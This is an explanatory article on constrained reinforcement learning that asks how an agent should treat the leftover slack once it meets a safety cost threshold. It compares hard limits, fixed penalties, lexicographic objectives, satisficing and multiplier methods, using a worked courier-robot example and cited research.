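# Satisficing and optimizing on safety constraints once the threshold is met

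## What it means for an agent to meet a safety threshold

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that measures how well the agent does its task. To limit harm, designers often add a second number, the cost, which measures unsafe events such as collisions. They then set a limit on the cost they will accept, called the safety threshold or cost budget. An agent meets the threshold when its expected cost is no higher than this limit.

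A safety limit rules out some behaviour but doesn't specify what an agent should do once it is within the limit. Suppose a delivery robot may cause 25 units of cost per run and causes only 5. It could keep trying to reduce that cost, use the other 20 units to deliver faster, or treat its deliveries as fast enough and change nothing. All three options respect the limit, but they lead to quite different behaviour.

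The same choice comes up with language models. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes a method that makes a model's answers as helpful as possible while keeping a harmlessness score above a threshold. It argues that some qualities of an answer, including harmlessness, only need to reach an acceptable level, and that raising the score further brings little benefit. Whether this is true of safety is disputed.

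### The constrained problem

A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent picks its actions: it assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Write J_r(π) for the total reward that a policy can expect over an episode (one complete run of the task), J_c(π) for the total cost it can expect, and d for the limit. Most papers also discount later steps so that they count for less, which makes no difference to what follows. In the notation of *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the designer's problem is then to

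maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which has been the standard model in the field since Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. The slack of a policy is d − J_c(π), the limit minus the actual cost, and it is positive when the cost is below the limit. Policies with zero slack make up the boundary. The constraint is binding if the policy that earns the most reward, ignoring the limit, would break it, because the limit changes what the agent does only in that case.

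Designers keep cost separate from reward because subtracting points for each collision may not prevent collisions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent facing a 100-point penalty for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects to earn more elsewhere. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) goes further and credits the separation with preventing agents from achieving high performance through harmful behaviour. However, this holds only above the limit, because below it a CMDP lets the agent trade harm for performance as freely as it could with a single reward. This raises the question about leftover room.

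### A courier robot

The differences are easy to compute in a small example with made-up numbers. A courier robot has three policies and a limit of 25.

| Policy | Reward (J_r) | Cost (J_c) | Slack (25 − J_c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Careful | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Fast | 30 | 45 | −20 |

The courier may also mix policies, for instance by tossing a coin at the start of each episode. If it drives fast in a fraction p of episodes and carefully in the rest, its expected reward is 10 + 20p and its expected cost is 5 + 40p. The cost reaches 25 at p = 1/2, where the reward is 20. Mixing fast driving with standing still does worse: the cost reaches 25 when the courier drives fast in five episodes out of nine, and the reward is then only about 16.7. So the solution of the CMDP is to drive carefully half the time and fast half the time, for a reward of 20 and a slack of exactly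 zero. (The limit applies to the average, so the fast episodes still cost 45 each in expectation.)

The constraint binds here because the fast policy, which the courier would otherwise choose, breaks it. With a limit of 50, the courier would drive fast and leave 5 units of slack unused, since no available policy could turn them into more reward.

### Four ways to write the objective

The CMDP is only one way of combining the two numbers. The table sets it beside three others.

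| Objective | What the agent maximizes | What counts as better once cost is under the limit | What the courier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | J_r, subject to J_c ≤ d | More reward | Mixes careful and fast equally: (20, 25) |
| Fixed penalty | J_r − λJ_c | More reward, and less cost at the constant price λ | Depends on λ |
| Clipped safety score | First min(−J_c, −d), then J_r | More reward | Mixes careful and fast equally: (20, 25) |
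| Strict priority for safety | First −J_c, then J_r | Less cost; reward only breaks ties | Stands still: (0, 0) |

The fixed penalty subtracts λ from the score for every unit of cost, starting from the first. The limit d does not appear in the formula, so the penalty per unit stays the same when the courier's cost drops below 25. The courier's behavior depends entirely on how well the designer guessed λ. If λ is below 0.5, the fast policy scores highest and the courier breaks the limit. At λ = 0.3, fast scores 16.5 and careful 8.5. Between 0.5 and 2, the careful policy scores highest, and above 2 the courier stands still. At exactly 0.5, careful, fast and every mix of them tie at 7.5, and no value of λ makes the equal mix the single best choice.

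Experiments show the same weakness. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks, also with a cost limit of 25. One agent, trained by simply subtracting cost from reward, stayed under the limit in seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest.

The clipped safety score comes from work on ranked objectives. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe a scheme in which the designer ranks the objectives by importance and, for all but the last, sets a threshold beyond which further improvement brings no benefit. In our example, safety is the more important objective and its score is −J_c, so lower cost means a higher score, but any score above −25 counts as −25. Standing still, driving carefully and mixing equally then all score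 −25, while driving fast scores −45. Of the three tied policies, the equal mix has the highest reward, so the agent chooses it, as it does under the hard limit. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the two formulations have the same solution whenever the agent can satisfy all its constraints at once.

They come apart when it cannot. Suppose that standing still were not an option and the limit were 3. The hard limit would then leave the courier with no permissible policy, whereas the clipped score would still rank careful (−5) above fast (−45). (In related work "slack" has another meaning: how far an objective may fall short of its own best value, as in arriving at most 20 percent later than the fastest route allows.)

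Many training methods combine the penalty with the clipped score as J_r − w·max(0, J_c − d), which subtracts w for each unit of cost above the limit d. For the courier, any w above 0.5 makes the equal mix the best policy. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) object that such penalties start only after the agent has broken the limit and give it no incentive to stay well inside it.

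If safety has strict priority over the task, there is no cut-off, and the smallest gain in safety outweighs any gain in the task. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) train agents to maximize one reward signal first and a second only as far as the first allows, and they apply the method to safety constraints. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) illustrate this ordering with an agent that plans four steps. From one starting point, the path to the right has a high reward but is riskier, so the agent goes left. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes right for the reward.

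Under strict priority, the courier stands still forever, because that is the only policy with no cost. A fixed penalty with λ above 2 has the same effect here, but the λ required depends on the rewards. If careful driving earned 1,000 instead of 10, λ would have to exceed 200 to keep the courier still. No finite λ is equivalent to strict priority, and Shakerinava and colleagues stress that a single number cannot represent such an ordering in general. Strict priority seems best suited to disasters that nobody would accept in exchange for any reward, and rather poorly suited to minor damage such as scraped paint.

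### Three pressures

People who say that a safe agent should "stop optimizing" may mean different things, because "optimizing" can refer to three pressures. Training can push cost down, and it can push reward up. It can also push cost up indirectly, because where working fast is dangerous, pushing reward up raises cost too, even though nobody rewards cost.

A courier that starts on the careful policy under a hard limit has a slack of 20, so nothing pushes its cost down. The incentive to increase reward is unchanged, and moving from careful toward fast driving adds half a unit of reward for each extra unit of cost. The courier therefore speeds up until its cost rises from 5 to the limit of 25. Someone who tracked only the cost would see the robot meet its safety requirement and then become five times as dangerous.

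Tomilin and colleagues illustrate this in one of their simulated tasks, where a rolling robot visits a series of goals in an arena full of hazards. An agent trained on reward alone cut straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals in an episode. A second agent, trained to increase reward while its estimated cost was within the limit and to reduce cost otherwise, avoided most of the hazards and reached 31. A single episode is weak evidence for the size of the gap. Still, the first agent drove through many hazards for only two extra goals, and an agent that maximizes reward will take even a gain that small unless something stops it.

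The indirect pressure is not always strong enough to matter. Tomilin and colleagues trained an agent on reward alone, and in two of the eight tasks at the easiest level it ended up under the limit anyway, so the constraint was not binding. This happened in one task at the middle level and in none at the hardest.

The advice to stop optimizing can therefore mean two things, with different results. If the designer removes only the pressure to reduce cost, the agent is still under pressure to increase reward, which pushes cost up to the limit when the constraint is binding. If the designer also removes the pressure to increase reward, the careful courier has no reason to speed up.

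### Satisficing

The idea of settling for enough predates reinforcement learning and comes from the study of human decisions. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing"*, traces it to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. The classic statement is Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), and a companion article of 1956 used the verb "satisfice" for it. Simon argued that people cannot carry out the calculations that economic theory required of them, and proposed that they divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory at an "aspiration level". Someone selling a house might count any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Simon argued that taking the first satisfactory offer makes sense, even though $25,000 is better than $16,000, because offers often arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before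 seeing the next. The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

Simon also put the idea in terms close to those of a CMDP. A planner can look for the best plan within certain limits, or it can treat a minimum reward as one more limit and accept any plan that meets them all. For the courier, the second approach adds the requirement J_r ≥ 10 to J_c ≤ 25. Careful driving and the equal mix both meet these requirements, so under Simon's rule the courier takes whichever it examines first and can end the search there.

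Satisficing can look like optimization with less effort, and Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018) show in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* that the two coincide if the aspiration level lies between the best option and the second best. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) argue that they differ in kind, because it matters to a satisficer whether the goal has already been reached. They cite foraging studies in which animals without enough food tend to prefer variable sources, while animals with enough tend to prefer reliable ones.

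Simon's decision makers settle for a good enough option because they lack the knowledge and computing power to find the best one. A designer who wants a capable agent to settle has a different motive, because the agent could find an option that is better by its own measure and the designer would rather it didn't. The term "satisficing" is also ambiguous about which objective the agent settles on. In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, the system satisfices on harmlessness and still maximizes helpfulness, while others want the agent to satisfice on the task.

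These distinctions lead to four answers about how to treat the slack that remains once an agent meets the threshold. The first is that pressure to improve safety should stop there. Common training methods do this with a multiplier on the safety penalty that falls while there is slack. The second is that safety should keep improving past the threshold, through either a mild incentive or strict priority. The third, more radical answer is that the agent should also stop maximizing the task and aim for an aspiration level of reward that it can easily reach. The fourth is that the designer should limit how selectively the agent chooses among actions. A quantilizer, for example, samples from the better part of a trusted range of actions instead of picking the best one.

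## The view that pressure on safety should stop at the threshold

On this view, an agent that meets its safety limit is safe enough and should use any remaining slack to improve at its task. Most work on constrained reinforcement learning relies on this assumption, since a constrained Markov decision process doesn't reward an agent for going further below the limit.

### The case for stopping

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue that safety requirements generally have a "saturation point", after which further reductions in harm make no useful difference. In a CMDP, the limit marks this point. If they are right, a courier that cuts its cost from 25 to 5 gives up half of its reward, 10 units out of 20, for extra safety that nobody needs. That loss matters if the task is useful, such as delivering medicine.

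The argument depends on where the limit came from. A limit that engineers derived from evidence about tolerable harm may well mark a saturation point. But researchers often just pick a number, and Ray and colleagues describe the limit as a hyperparameter, a setting that the designer chooses by hand. There is no particular reason for harm to stop mattering at a number picked that way.

Ray and colleagues do not apply the idea consistently either. They compare training runs by cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. If two agents both meet the limit and earn the same reward, they give the higher rank to the one with the lower cost rate, on the grounds that fewer unsafe things happened. This is partly because the cost rate includes the early period before an agent has learned to meet the limit. But an agent that met the limit from its first step could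 still improve its rank by cutting cost further.

Another argument is that a limit on harm is easier to set than a penalty for it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If designers fix the fine in advance, the car may still earn more by driving recklessly. They can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and let the training method adjust the fine until the car meets it. Designers usually know more about the collision rate they can accept than about the fine that would produce it, and Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety before training starts.

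*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) develops this argument for deep learning in general. A limit has the same units as the quantity it restricts, so it carries over from one task to another more easily than a penalty coefficient does. It also makes a safety standard harder to relax unnoticed. A developer who raises a limit from 25 to 40 visibly relaxes the standard, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient has much the same effect but can pass for routine tuning.

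Their experiments show how hard it can be to hit a target with a fixed penalty. In one, a classifier had to give a certain class an average predicted probability of at least 70 percent. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between roughly 50 and 54 percent, and the six largest pushed it to 75 percent or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a penalty that adjusts itself during training, and 15 of them reached the target. The self-adjusting penalty gave an accuracy of 84 percent at the target, while the fixed penalty that came closest met the requirement with room to spare and had an accuracy of only 74 percent. That ten-point gap is a measured example of the price of overshooting a requirement. (Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a fixed coefficient that works.)

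Sometimes no fixed penalty coefficient works. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimizing cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The best permitted point is x = arcsin(ε), where sin(x) equals ε. A fixed penalty with coefficient c turns the problem into minimizing cos(x) + c·sin(x), and that curve bends downwards, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the constraint. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the constraint by more than necessary and gives the worst possible value of cos(x).

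These are good reasons to state a limit, but they don't show that pressure on safety should end there. A designer could set a limit of 25 and still slightly penalize each unit of cost below it. Ruling that out requires the claim about saturation, or at least the claim that further caution would sacrifice more than it gains. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for requirements that are not negotiable, such as a memory budget on a phone. They accept that penalties may suit preferences and proxies with no clear threshold, where a hard limit can impose a sharper cutoff than the problem warrants. Many kinds of harm seem closer to the second group.

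### How the price on harm rises and falls

The most common way to put the view into practice is a multiplier. The training method combines reward and cost into one score, J_r − λ(J_c − d), where the multiplier λ is the price in reward of one unit of cost. After each round of training, it updates the price by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η is a step size. Cost above the limit raises the price and slack lowers it. The maximum keeps the price from going below zero, where it would become a bonus for causing harm.

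Suppose the courier has a limit of 25 and η = 0.01, and in each round it finds the policy with the highest score at the current value of λ. The term λd is the same for every policy, so policies can be compared by J_r − λJ_c alone, which is always 0 for standing still.

| λ | Careful: 10 − 5λ | Fast: 30 − 45λ | Policy chosen | J_c − d | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7 | 3 | Careful | −20 | 0.4 |
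| 0.4 | 8 | 12 | Fast | +20 | 0.6 |

After two rounds λ is back at 0.6 and the cycle repeats. The courier alternates between careful and fast driving, with an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 20. These averages are exactly those of the CMDP's solution, although the courier never chooses at random. If training starts at λ = 0, as it often does, the courier first drives fast for three rounds, breaking the cost limit, while λ climbs to 0.6.

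The pressure on safety therefore continues after the courier meets its limit. At λ = 0.6, the courier has a slack of 20 and is still penalized 0.6 for each unit of cost. The slack lowers λ for the next round, and once λ has fallen far enough, the courier speeds up.

Updating the multiplier also does not settle on a single good policy. A designer who stops training after some round gets either a careful courier that leaves 20 units of slack or a fast one that exceeds the limit by 20. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove that this problem is general. If at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare, and some technical conditions hold, an agent that keeps updating its multiplier will meet the limit in the long run with probability one. Its average reward will be within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the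 largest gap between the cost of a step and the limit. If we treat each of the courier's runs as a single step with a fixed cost, B is 25 and the shortfall is at most about 3.1, though in the cycle above it is zero. However, the guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions, and any one policy in the sequence may be far from optimal.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at a point between them. An agent that chooses at random between staying and moving on can do this, but no fixed weighting of the goals trains it to do so. They propose to keep updating the multiplier after training and to give the agent its current value as an extra input. A courier built this way would follow a fast run with a careful one, and vice versa, so that its average stays at the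 limit.

In larger systems the swings can be a serious problem. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain them with control theory, the branch of engineering behind devices such as thermostats. The usual update to the penalty weight adds up all past violations and subtracts all past slack, which engineers call integral control. This method reacts late, because the weight keeps rising while the safety cost falls towards the limit and keeps falling while the cost climbs back up. When they trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons, the cost and the weight swung up and down throughout training. They damp the swings by adding one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to how quickly the cost is changing.

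Stooke and colleagues also describe the limit as a setpoint, like the temperature on a thermostat, and learning for reward as a force that pushes cost upwards. The comparison fits a binding constraint. The multiplier isn't meant to keep a courier at a cost of 5, just as a thermostat set to 20 degrees isn't meant to keep a house at 12.

### What a unit of slack is worth

At one value of the penalty weight λ, the courier has no reason to prefer careful driving to fast driving, or the reverse. For any λ of zero or more, let g(λ) be the highest score J_r − λ(J_c − d) that any policy can reach. With the limit d set at 25, standing still scores 25λ, careful driving scores 10 + 20λ and fast driving scores 30 − 20λ, and g(λ) is the largest of the three. It is smallest at λ = 0.5, where careful and fast driving both score 20.

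Now take any policy π that meets the limit. Its slack d − J_c(π) is not negative, so

J_r(π) ≤ J_r(π) + λ(d − J_c(π)) ≤ g(λ).

Therefore, no permitted policy can earn more than 20. The equal mix of careful and fast driving earns exactly 20, so for this policy both inequalities must be equalities, and the first is an equality only if λ(d − J_c(π)) = 0. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that at the optimum either λ or the slack, d − J_c(π), is zero. With a limit of 25, λ is 0.5 and there is no slack. With a limit of 50, the courier drives fast and leaves 5 units of slack, so λ is zero.

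The price at the optimum, which economists call the shadow price, is the reward that one more unit of cost budget would bring. If the limit rises from 25 to 26, the courier can drive fast in 52.5 percent of its runs instead of 50 percent, and its reward rises from 20 to 20.5. If the limit falls to 24, the reward drops to 19.5.

The shadow price measures how much useful work is lost to further caution. As the courier reduces its cost from 25 to 5, it loses half a unit of reward for each unit of cost it avoids. At 5 it is driving carefully all the time, and it can reduce cost further only by standing still in some of its runs, which loses 2 units of reward for each unit avoided. A designer who sets the limit at 25 and wants no pressure below it is in effect judging that avoiding one more unit of harm is worth no more than half a unit of reward. Someone who thinks a scraped fender matters more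 than that should want a lower limit, or a penalty that continues below the limit.

### Why the best permitted policy uses the whole budget

The courier's optimum has zero slack, and Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this holds whenever the constraint binds. Their theorem assumes a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, in which later steps count for less. The agent may use any stationary policy, meaning any rule that depends only on the current state, including rules that choose at random. At least one policy must meet the limit, and every policy that would earn the most reward without the limit must exceed it. Under these assumptions, every policy that solves the constrained problem has a cost of exactly d.

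The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps weighted less. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Any weighted average of two policies' frequencies gives the frequencies of some policy, so any two policies can be mixed in any proportion. The rest of the proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that a solution π* of the constrained problem leaves some slack, so that J_c(π*) < d. Let π_r be a policy that earns the most reward when the limit is ignored. By assumption, J_c(π_r) > d.
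2. Then π_r earns strictly more than π*. If they earned the same, π* would be a policy with the highest possible reward that also meets the limit, and the assumptions exclude this.
3. Mix the two, with a share p of π_r and 1 − p of π*. The reward of the mix is (1 − p)J_r(π*) + pJ_r(π_r), which is higher than J_r(π*) for any p above zero.
4. The cost of the mix is (1 − p)J_c(π*) + pJ_c(π_r). This stays within the limit as long as p is at most (d − J_c(π*)) / (J_c(π_r) − J_c(π*)), which is a positive number.
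5. So there is a mix that meets the limit and earns more than π*, which contradicts the claim that π* was a solution. Hence J_c(π*) = d.

For the courier, π* would be careful driving and π_r would be fast driving. The largest permitted share of fast driving is one half, as in the equal mix.

The theorem does not apply if the policy with the highest reward is already safe enough, as happened in a few of the simulated tasks of Tomilin and colleagues. It also requires that the agent be able to mix policies. If the courier has to choose only one of its three policies, careful driving is the best permitted option and 20 units of slack remain. Fan and colleagues note that the result carries over to neural networks only if the network can represent a policy that is as good as the best one overall. The theorem shows that an agent that succeeds in maximizing reward under a binding limit will use the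 whole budget, but it gives no reason to think that doing so is desirable.

### Turning slack into reward on purpose

An agent may stop short of the optimum and leave slack behind, and Fan and colleagues work out what it could gain by using some of it. Let g_r be the gradient of reward, which is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises reward fastest, and g_c the gradient of cost. Suppose the agent uses up a fraction β of its slack by moving along g_c. To a first approximation, its reward changes by

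β × slack × (g_r · g_c) / ‖g_c‖².

Suppose the careful courier's only parameter is the share of fast runs. As this share goes from 0 to 1, reward rises by 20 and cost by 40, so the last factor is 20 × 40 / 40² = 0.5, which is again the shadow price. Using half of the 20 units of slack adds 0.5 × 20 × 0.5 = 5 units of reward, and the courier ends up with a reward of 15 and a cost of 15.

The gain is positive only if g_r · g_c is positive, that is, if the change that raises cost also tends to raise reward. If the two gradients point in unrelated or opposite directions, moving along g_c towards the limit makes the agent more dangerous without increasing its reward. The slack must also be small enough for the approximation to hold.

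Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient, the training method that Fan and colleagues build on this idea, splits every update into two parts. One part raises reward while leaving cost unchanged to a first approximation. The other moves cost towards the limit with a force proportional to the distance, so it reduces cost when the agent is over the limit and increases cost when the agent is under it.

This goes further than an ordinary multiplier. Fan and colleagues show that their update amounts to using the price

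(g_r · g_c) / ‖g_c‖² + k(J_c − d) / ‖g_c‖,

where k is the strength of the pull towards the limit. For the careful courier the price comes to 0.5 − 0.5k, which is negative if k is above 1. The method would then pay the courier for causing harm until the slack had shrunk. An ordinary multiplier can't do that, because its price stops at zero.

The difference matters most if the constraint does not bind. Suppose the policy with the highest reward had a cost of 10 and the limit were 25. An ordinary multiplier would fall to zero and leave the agent at that policy. The gradient of reward is zero there, so the boundary-seeking update would only push cost up towards 25, which would lower reward. Fan and colleagues prove that cost converges to the limit from either side, given exact gradients and a cost gradient that never vanishes, and the proof does not require the constraint to bind. They add that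 the end point satisfies the usual conditions for an optimum only if it is at least locally the best permitted policy. A designer would need to know in advance that the limit binds, and often won't.

The experimental support is thin so far. Fan and colleagues tested a practical version of the method on one task, in which a simple simulated robot drives to goals while avoiding hazards. They compared it with a method that switches between raising reward and cutting cost depending on whether the agent meets the limit, and with another that combines the two gradients directly. The boundary-seeking agent earned the most reward and kept its cost near the limit, while the other two agents' costs settled well below it. Fan and colleagues say this does not establish a general ranking. They also did not compare the method with an ordinary multiplier, and their convergence proofs do not cover the estimated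 and rescaled gradients that the practical version uses. Their main new measure is the distance between an agent's cost and the limit, with smaller values counting as better. An agent whose cost is 15 units below the limit therefore scores badly, which makes sense only if cutting cost below the limit has no value.

### Loosening the limit early in training

If the limit is a standard for the finished agent, one might also let the agent exceed it for a while during training. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* that strict limits at the start can trap an agent in poor solutions. In their example, a robot that has to get past obstacles may settle on a long detour if it tries to avoid collisions from the outset. It can instead ignore collisions at first, find the direct route, and then learn to follow it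 without hitting anything.

Their method adds an extra safety budget to the limit. The extra budget applies mainly when the agent is in an unsafe state and learning to avoid it, and a factor that falls from nearly 1 towards 0 shrinks it as training goes on. In one of their four simulated tasks, a drone had to fly in a circle without leaving a safe region. Its reward and cost both started high, close to those of an agent with no limit, and the cost then fell to the limit. Across the four tasks, the method earned at least as much reward as the best competing method with a limit, and its final cost was at or very close to the limit.

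In another task, Xu and colleagues set the cost limit for a four-legged robot close to the average cost of an unconstrained agent, so the limit restricted almost nothing. Their agent did about as well as the unconstrained one, but some competing methods did much worse. Strict enforcement during training can apparently hurt performance even when the final limit is loose.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may break the limit early in training. This is harmless in a simulator but may be unacceptable on a real road. Ray and colleagues' cost rate would count all of that early harm against the agent, even if the finished policy were perfectly safe. Xu and colleagues' method therefore suits training in simulation, where only the harm the agent does after training matters.

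### Ranked objectives with a cut-off

A clipped safety score also supports this view, but without setting a penalty per unit of harm. The idea entered reinforcement learning in 1998, when Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari's *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* applied it to the problem of Leibniz's ass, a hungry donkey standing halfway between two plates of food. If the donkey walks to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other. It is too greedy to risk that, so it stays put and starves.

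Their solution ranks the two goals and caps the first at a threshold. The ass first compares its options by how much it would eat, but treats any amount above what it needs to survive as the same. Among the options that keep it alive, it picks the one that loses the least food to thieves. Without the cap, it would eat as much as it could, and would guard the plates only when that made no difference to how much it ate.

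For the courier, safety takes the place of food. Suppose this time that it can't mix policies. Careful driving then ties with standing still on safety and earns more reward, so the courier chooses it and ends up with a cost of 5 and a slack of 20. The courier is much safer than the limit requires, even though it has no incentive to be, because none of its options would turn the slack into reward.

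Suppose the courier also has a fourth policy, brisk driving, with a reward of 12 and a cost of 24. Brisk driving also ties on safety and has a higher reward, so the courier switches to it and causes almost five times as much harm for 2 extra units of reward. The pressure on safety was already zero before the switch, so the search for reward used up the slack.

Learning with clipped objectives has proved difficult. The standard algorithm adapts Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the future reward it can expect from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The adaptation caps each estimate at the threshold and uses lower-ranked objectives to choose among the acceptable actions. Gabor and colleagues acknowledged that their way of computing the capped values gives only a lower bound, so the algorithm may miss the best solutions.

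In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Czarnecki (2018) trained simulated cars to handle lanes and intersections. They warn that the resulting policies may miss the safety threshold even when another policy could reach it, and "can be arbitrarily bad". One cause is that the algorithm caps each outcome's safety score at the threshold before averaging. Suppose an action leads to a score of −10 half the time and −40 the other half. Its average is −25, which meets a threshold of −25. Capping first turns the −10 into −25 and leaves the −40 unchanged, so the average becomes −32.5 and an acceptable action looks unsafe. Errors in the neural network's estimates make this worse. In one safety example, the tolerable error is only about 1 percent of the threshold if the agent discounts each later step by 1 percent.

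Tercan and Prabhu also report an earlier finding by Vamplew and colleagues that the algorithm fails when the objective with the threshold accumulates during a run, because it ignores what the agent has already accumulated. This matters a great deal for safety because collisions accumulate this way. A courier that has already caused 24 units of cost in a run would still accept any action with an expected future cost of up to 25, so it could finish far above the limit.

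Tercan and Prabhu describe another failure. In a small maze, the agent's first objective is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles on the way. If later rewards count for less, only the final step into the goal has a value that reaches the threshold. At every other step the first objective looks unsatisfied, so the agent takes the shortest route and ignores the bad tiles. If later rewards count in full, every action reaches the threshold because the agent could still go to the goal later, so it may never get there.

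Tercan and Prabhu's alternative adjusts the policy directly. It improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold and rejects changes that would damage the objectives ranked above it. In two maze experiments with ten training runs each, it found a policy that succeeded at least 90 percent of the time in seven runs of one experiment and four of the other. That improves on an algorithm that fails completely in these settings, but it is hardly reliable enough for anything dangerous. Tercan and Prabhu also noticed that cautious updates tend to carry an objective past its threshold even though nothing rewards this. They let the agent give up this extra margin to help the objective it is currently improving.

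Li and Czarnecki replaced the fixed threshold with a relative one. Their cars accept any action whose estimated safety is within a set distance of the safest action available at that moment. This standard is easier to learn, but when a car finds a safer way to cross an intersection, it may have to give up an action that was acceptable until then. With a fixed threshold, it could carry on as before.

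## The view that safety should keep improving past the threshold

On this view, a limit marks the most harm a designer will tolerate, and an agent that has met it should keep reducing harm as far as is reasonable. British employers and nuclear plants have worked under rules like this for decades, so most of the practical experience comes from outside AI. Supporters disagree about how much reward an agent should give up for safety. Some would trade reward for safety at a fixed rate, while others would give up any amount of reward for the smallest gain in safety.

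### Why harm below the limit still counts

If every unit of cost represents similar damage, cutting the courier's total below the threshold, from 25 to 24, is worth as much as cutting it from 26 to 25. A scraped fender, for example, costs the same to repair whether the total for the run is 20 or 30.

Radiation protection is based on the assumption that reducing a dose always reduces the risk of harm. In a draft of its recommendations, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) presumed that even small doses above the natural background carry some chance of harming health, so it recommended considering stricter measures even below its own dose constraints. In the usual model, called linear no-threshold, cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, starting from zero. The assumption matters most at low doses, but it is hard to test there because, as Pappas (2026) explains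 in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, it is far harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer.

Limits also depend a good deal on convention. American radiation workers may receive up to 5,000 millirem a year, while ICRP recommends an average of 2,000 (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The US regulator declined to adopt the lower figure partly because workers were already receiving less than that and changing the rules is expensive. UKOPA's guide for pipeline operators, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), reports that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. Since death is just as bad for a worker,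 the figures reflect what society will tolerate rather than where harm begins.

A hard limit can also lead an agent to reject safety improvements that would barely reduce its reward. Suppose the courier's limit is 50, so that it may always drive fast, for a reward of 30 and a cost of 45. It then finds a detour with a reward of 29.9 and a cost of 20. Under the hard limit it ignores the detour, because both routes are permissible and driving fast earns slightly more reward, even though the detour would lower the cost by 25 and the reward by only 0.1.

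Better safety equipment can also fail to make the courier safer. With the limit back at 25, a soft bumper that removes a fifth of the harm from every policy lowers the harm from careful driving to 4 and from fast driving to 36. The courier can then drive fast in about 66 percent of its runs instead of half, which raises its reward from 20 to about 23.1 and keeps its average harm at 25. As long as the constraint binds, the courier uses the bumper's whole benefit to drive fast more often.

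This argument assumes that the harm keeps adding up at low levels. Where it doesn't, improving safety past the threshold only wastes reward. For example, in an experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, overshooting a requirement came with a loss of ten points of accuracy.

### A fixed price for every unit of harm

The fixed penalty, J_r − λJ_c, keeps up the pressure below the limit. The table gives the courier's scores at three prices.

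| λ | Stand still | Careful: 10 − 5λ | Fast: 30 − 45λ | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 8.5 | 16.5 | Fast |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | −15 | Careful |
| 3 | 0 | −5 | −105 | Stand still |

As λ rises, the courier switches from fast to careful driving at λ = 0.5 and from careful driving to standing still at λ = 2, because those are the amounts of reward it gives up per unit of cost avoided.

If the designer really wants 25 units of harm, it is a defect that the penalty doesn't single out the equal mix. But suppose one unit of harm is as bad as one unit of reward is good, so that the right penalty is 1 per unit of harm. The equal mix then has a net value of 20 − 25 = −5, which is worse than leaving the courier in the garage, even though the mix is the ideal solution under the hard limit. Careful driving has a net value of 5. With the right penalty, the designer doesn't need the limit at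 all, and the soft bumper now helps, because the courier drives carefully with or without it and the harm falls from 5 to 4.

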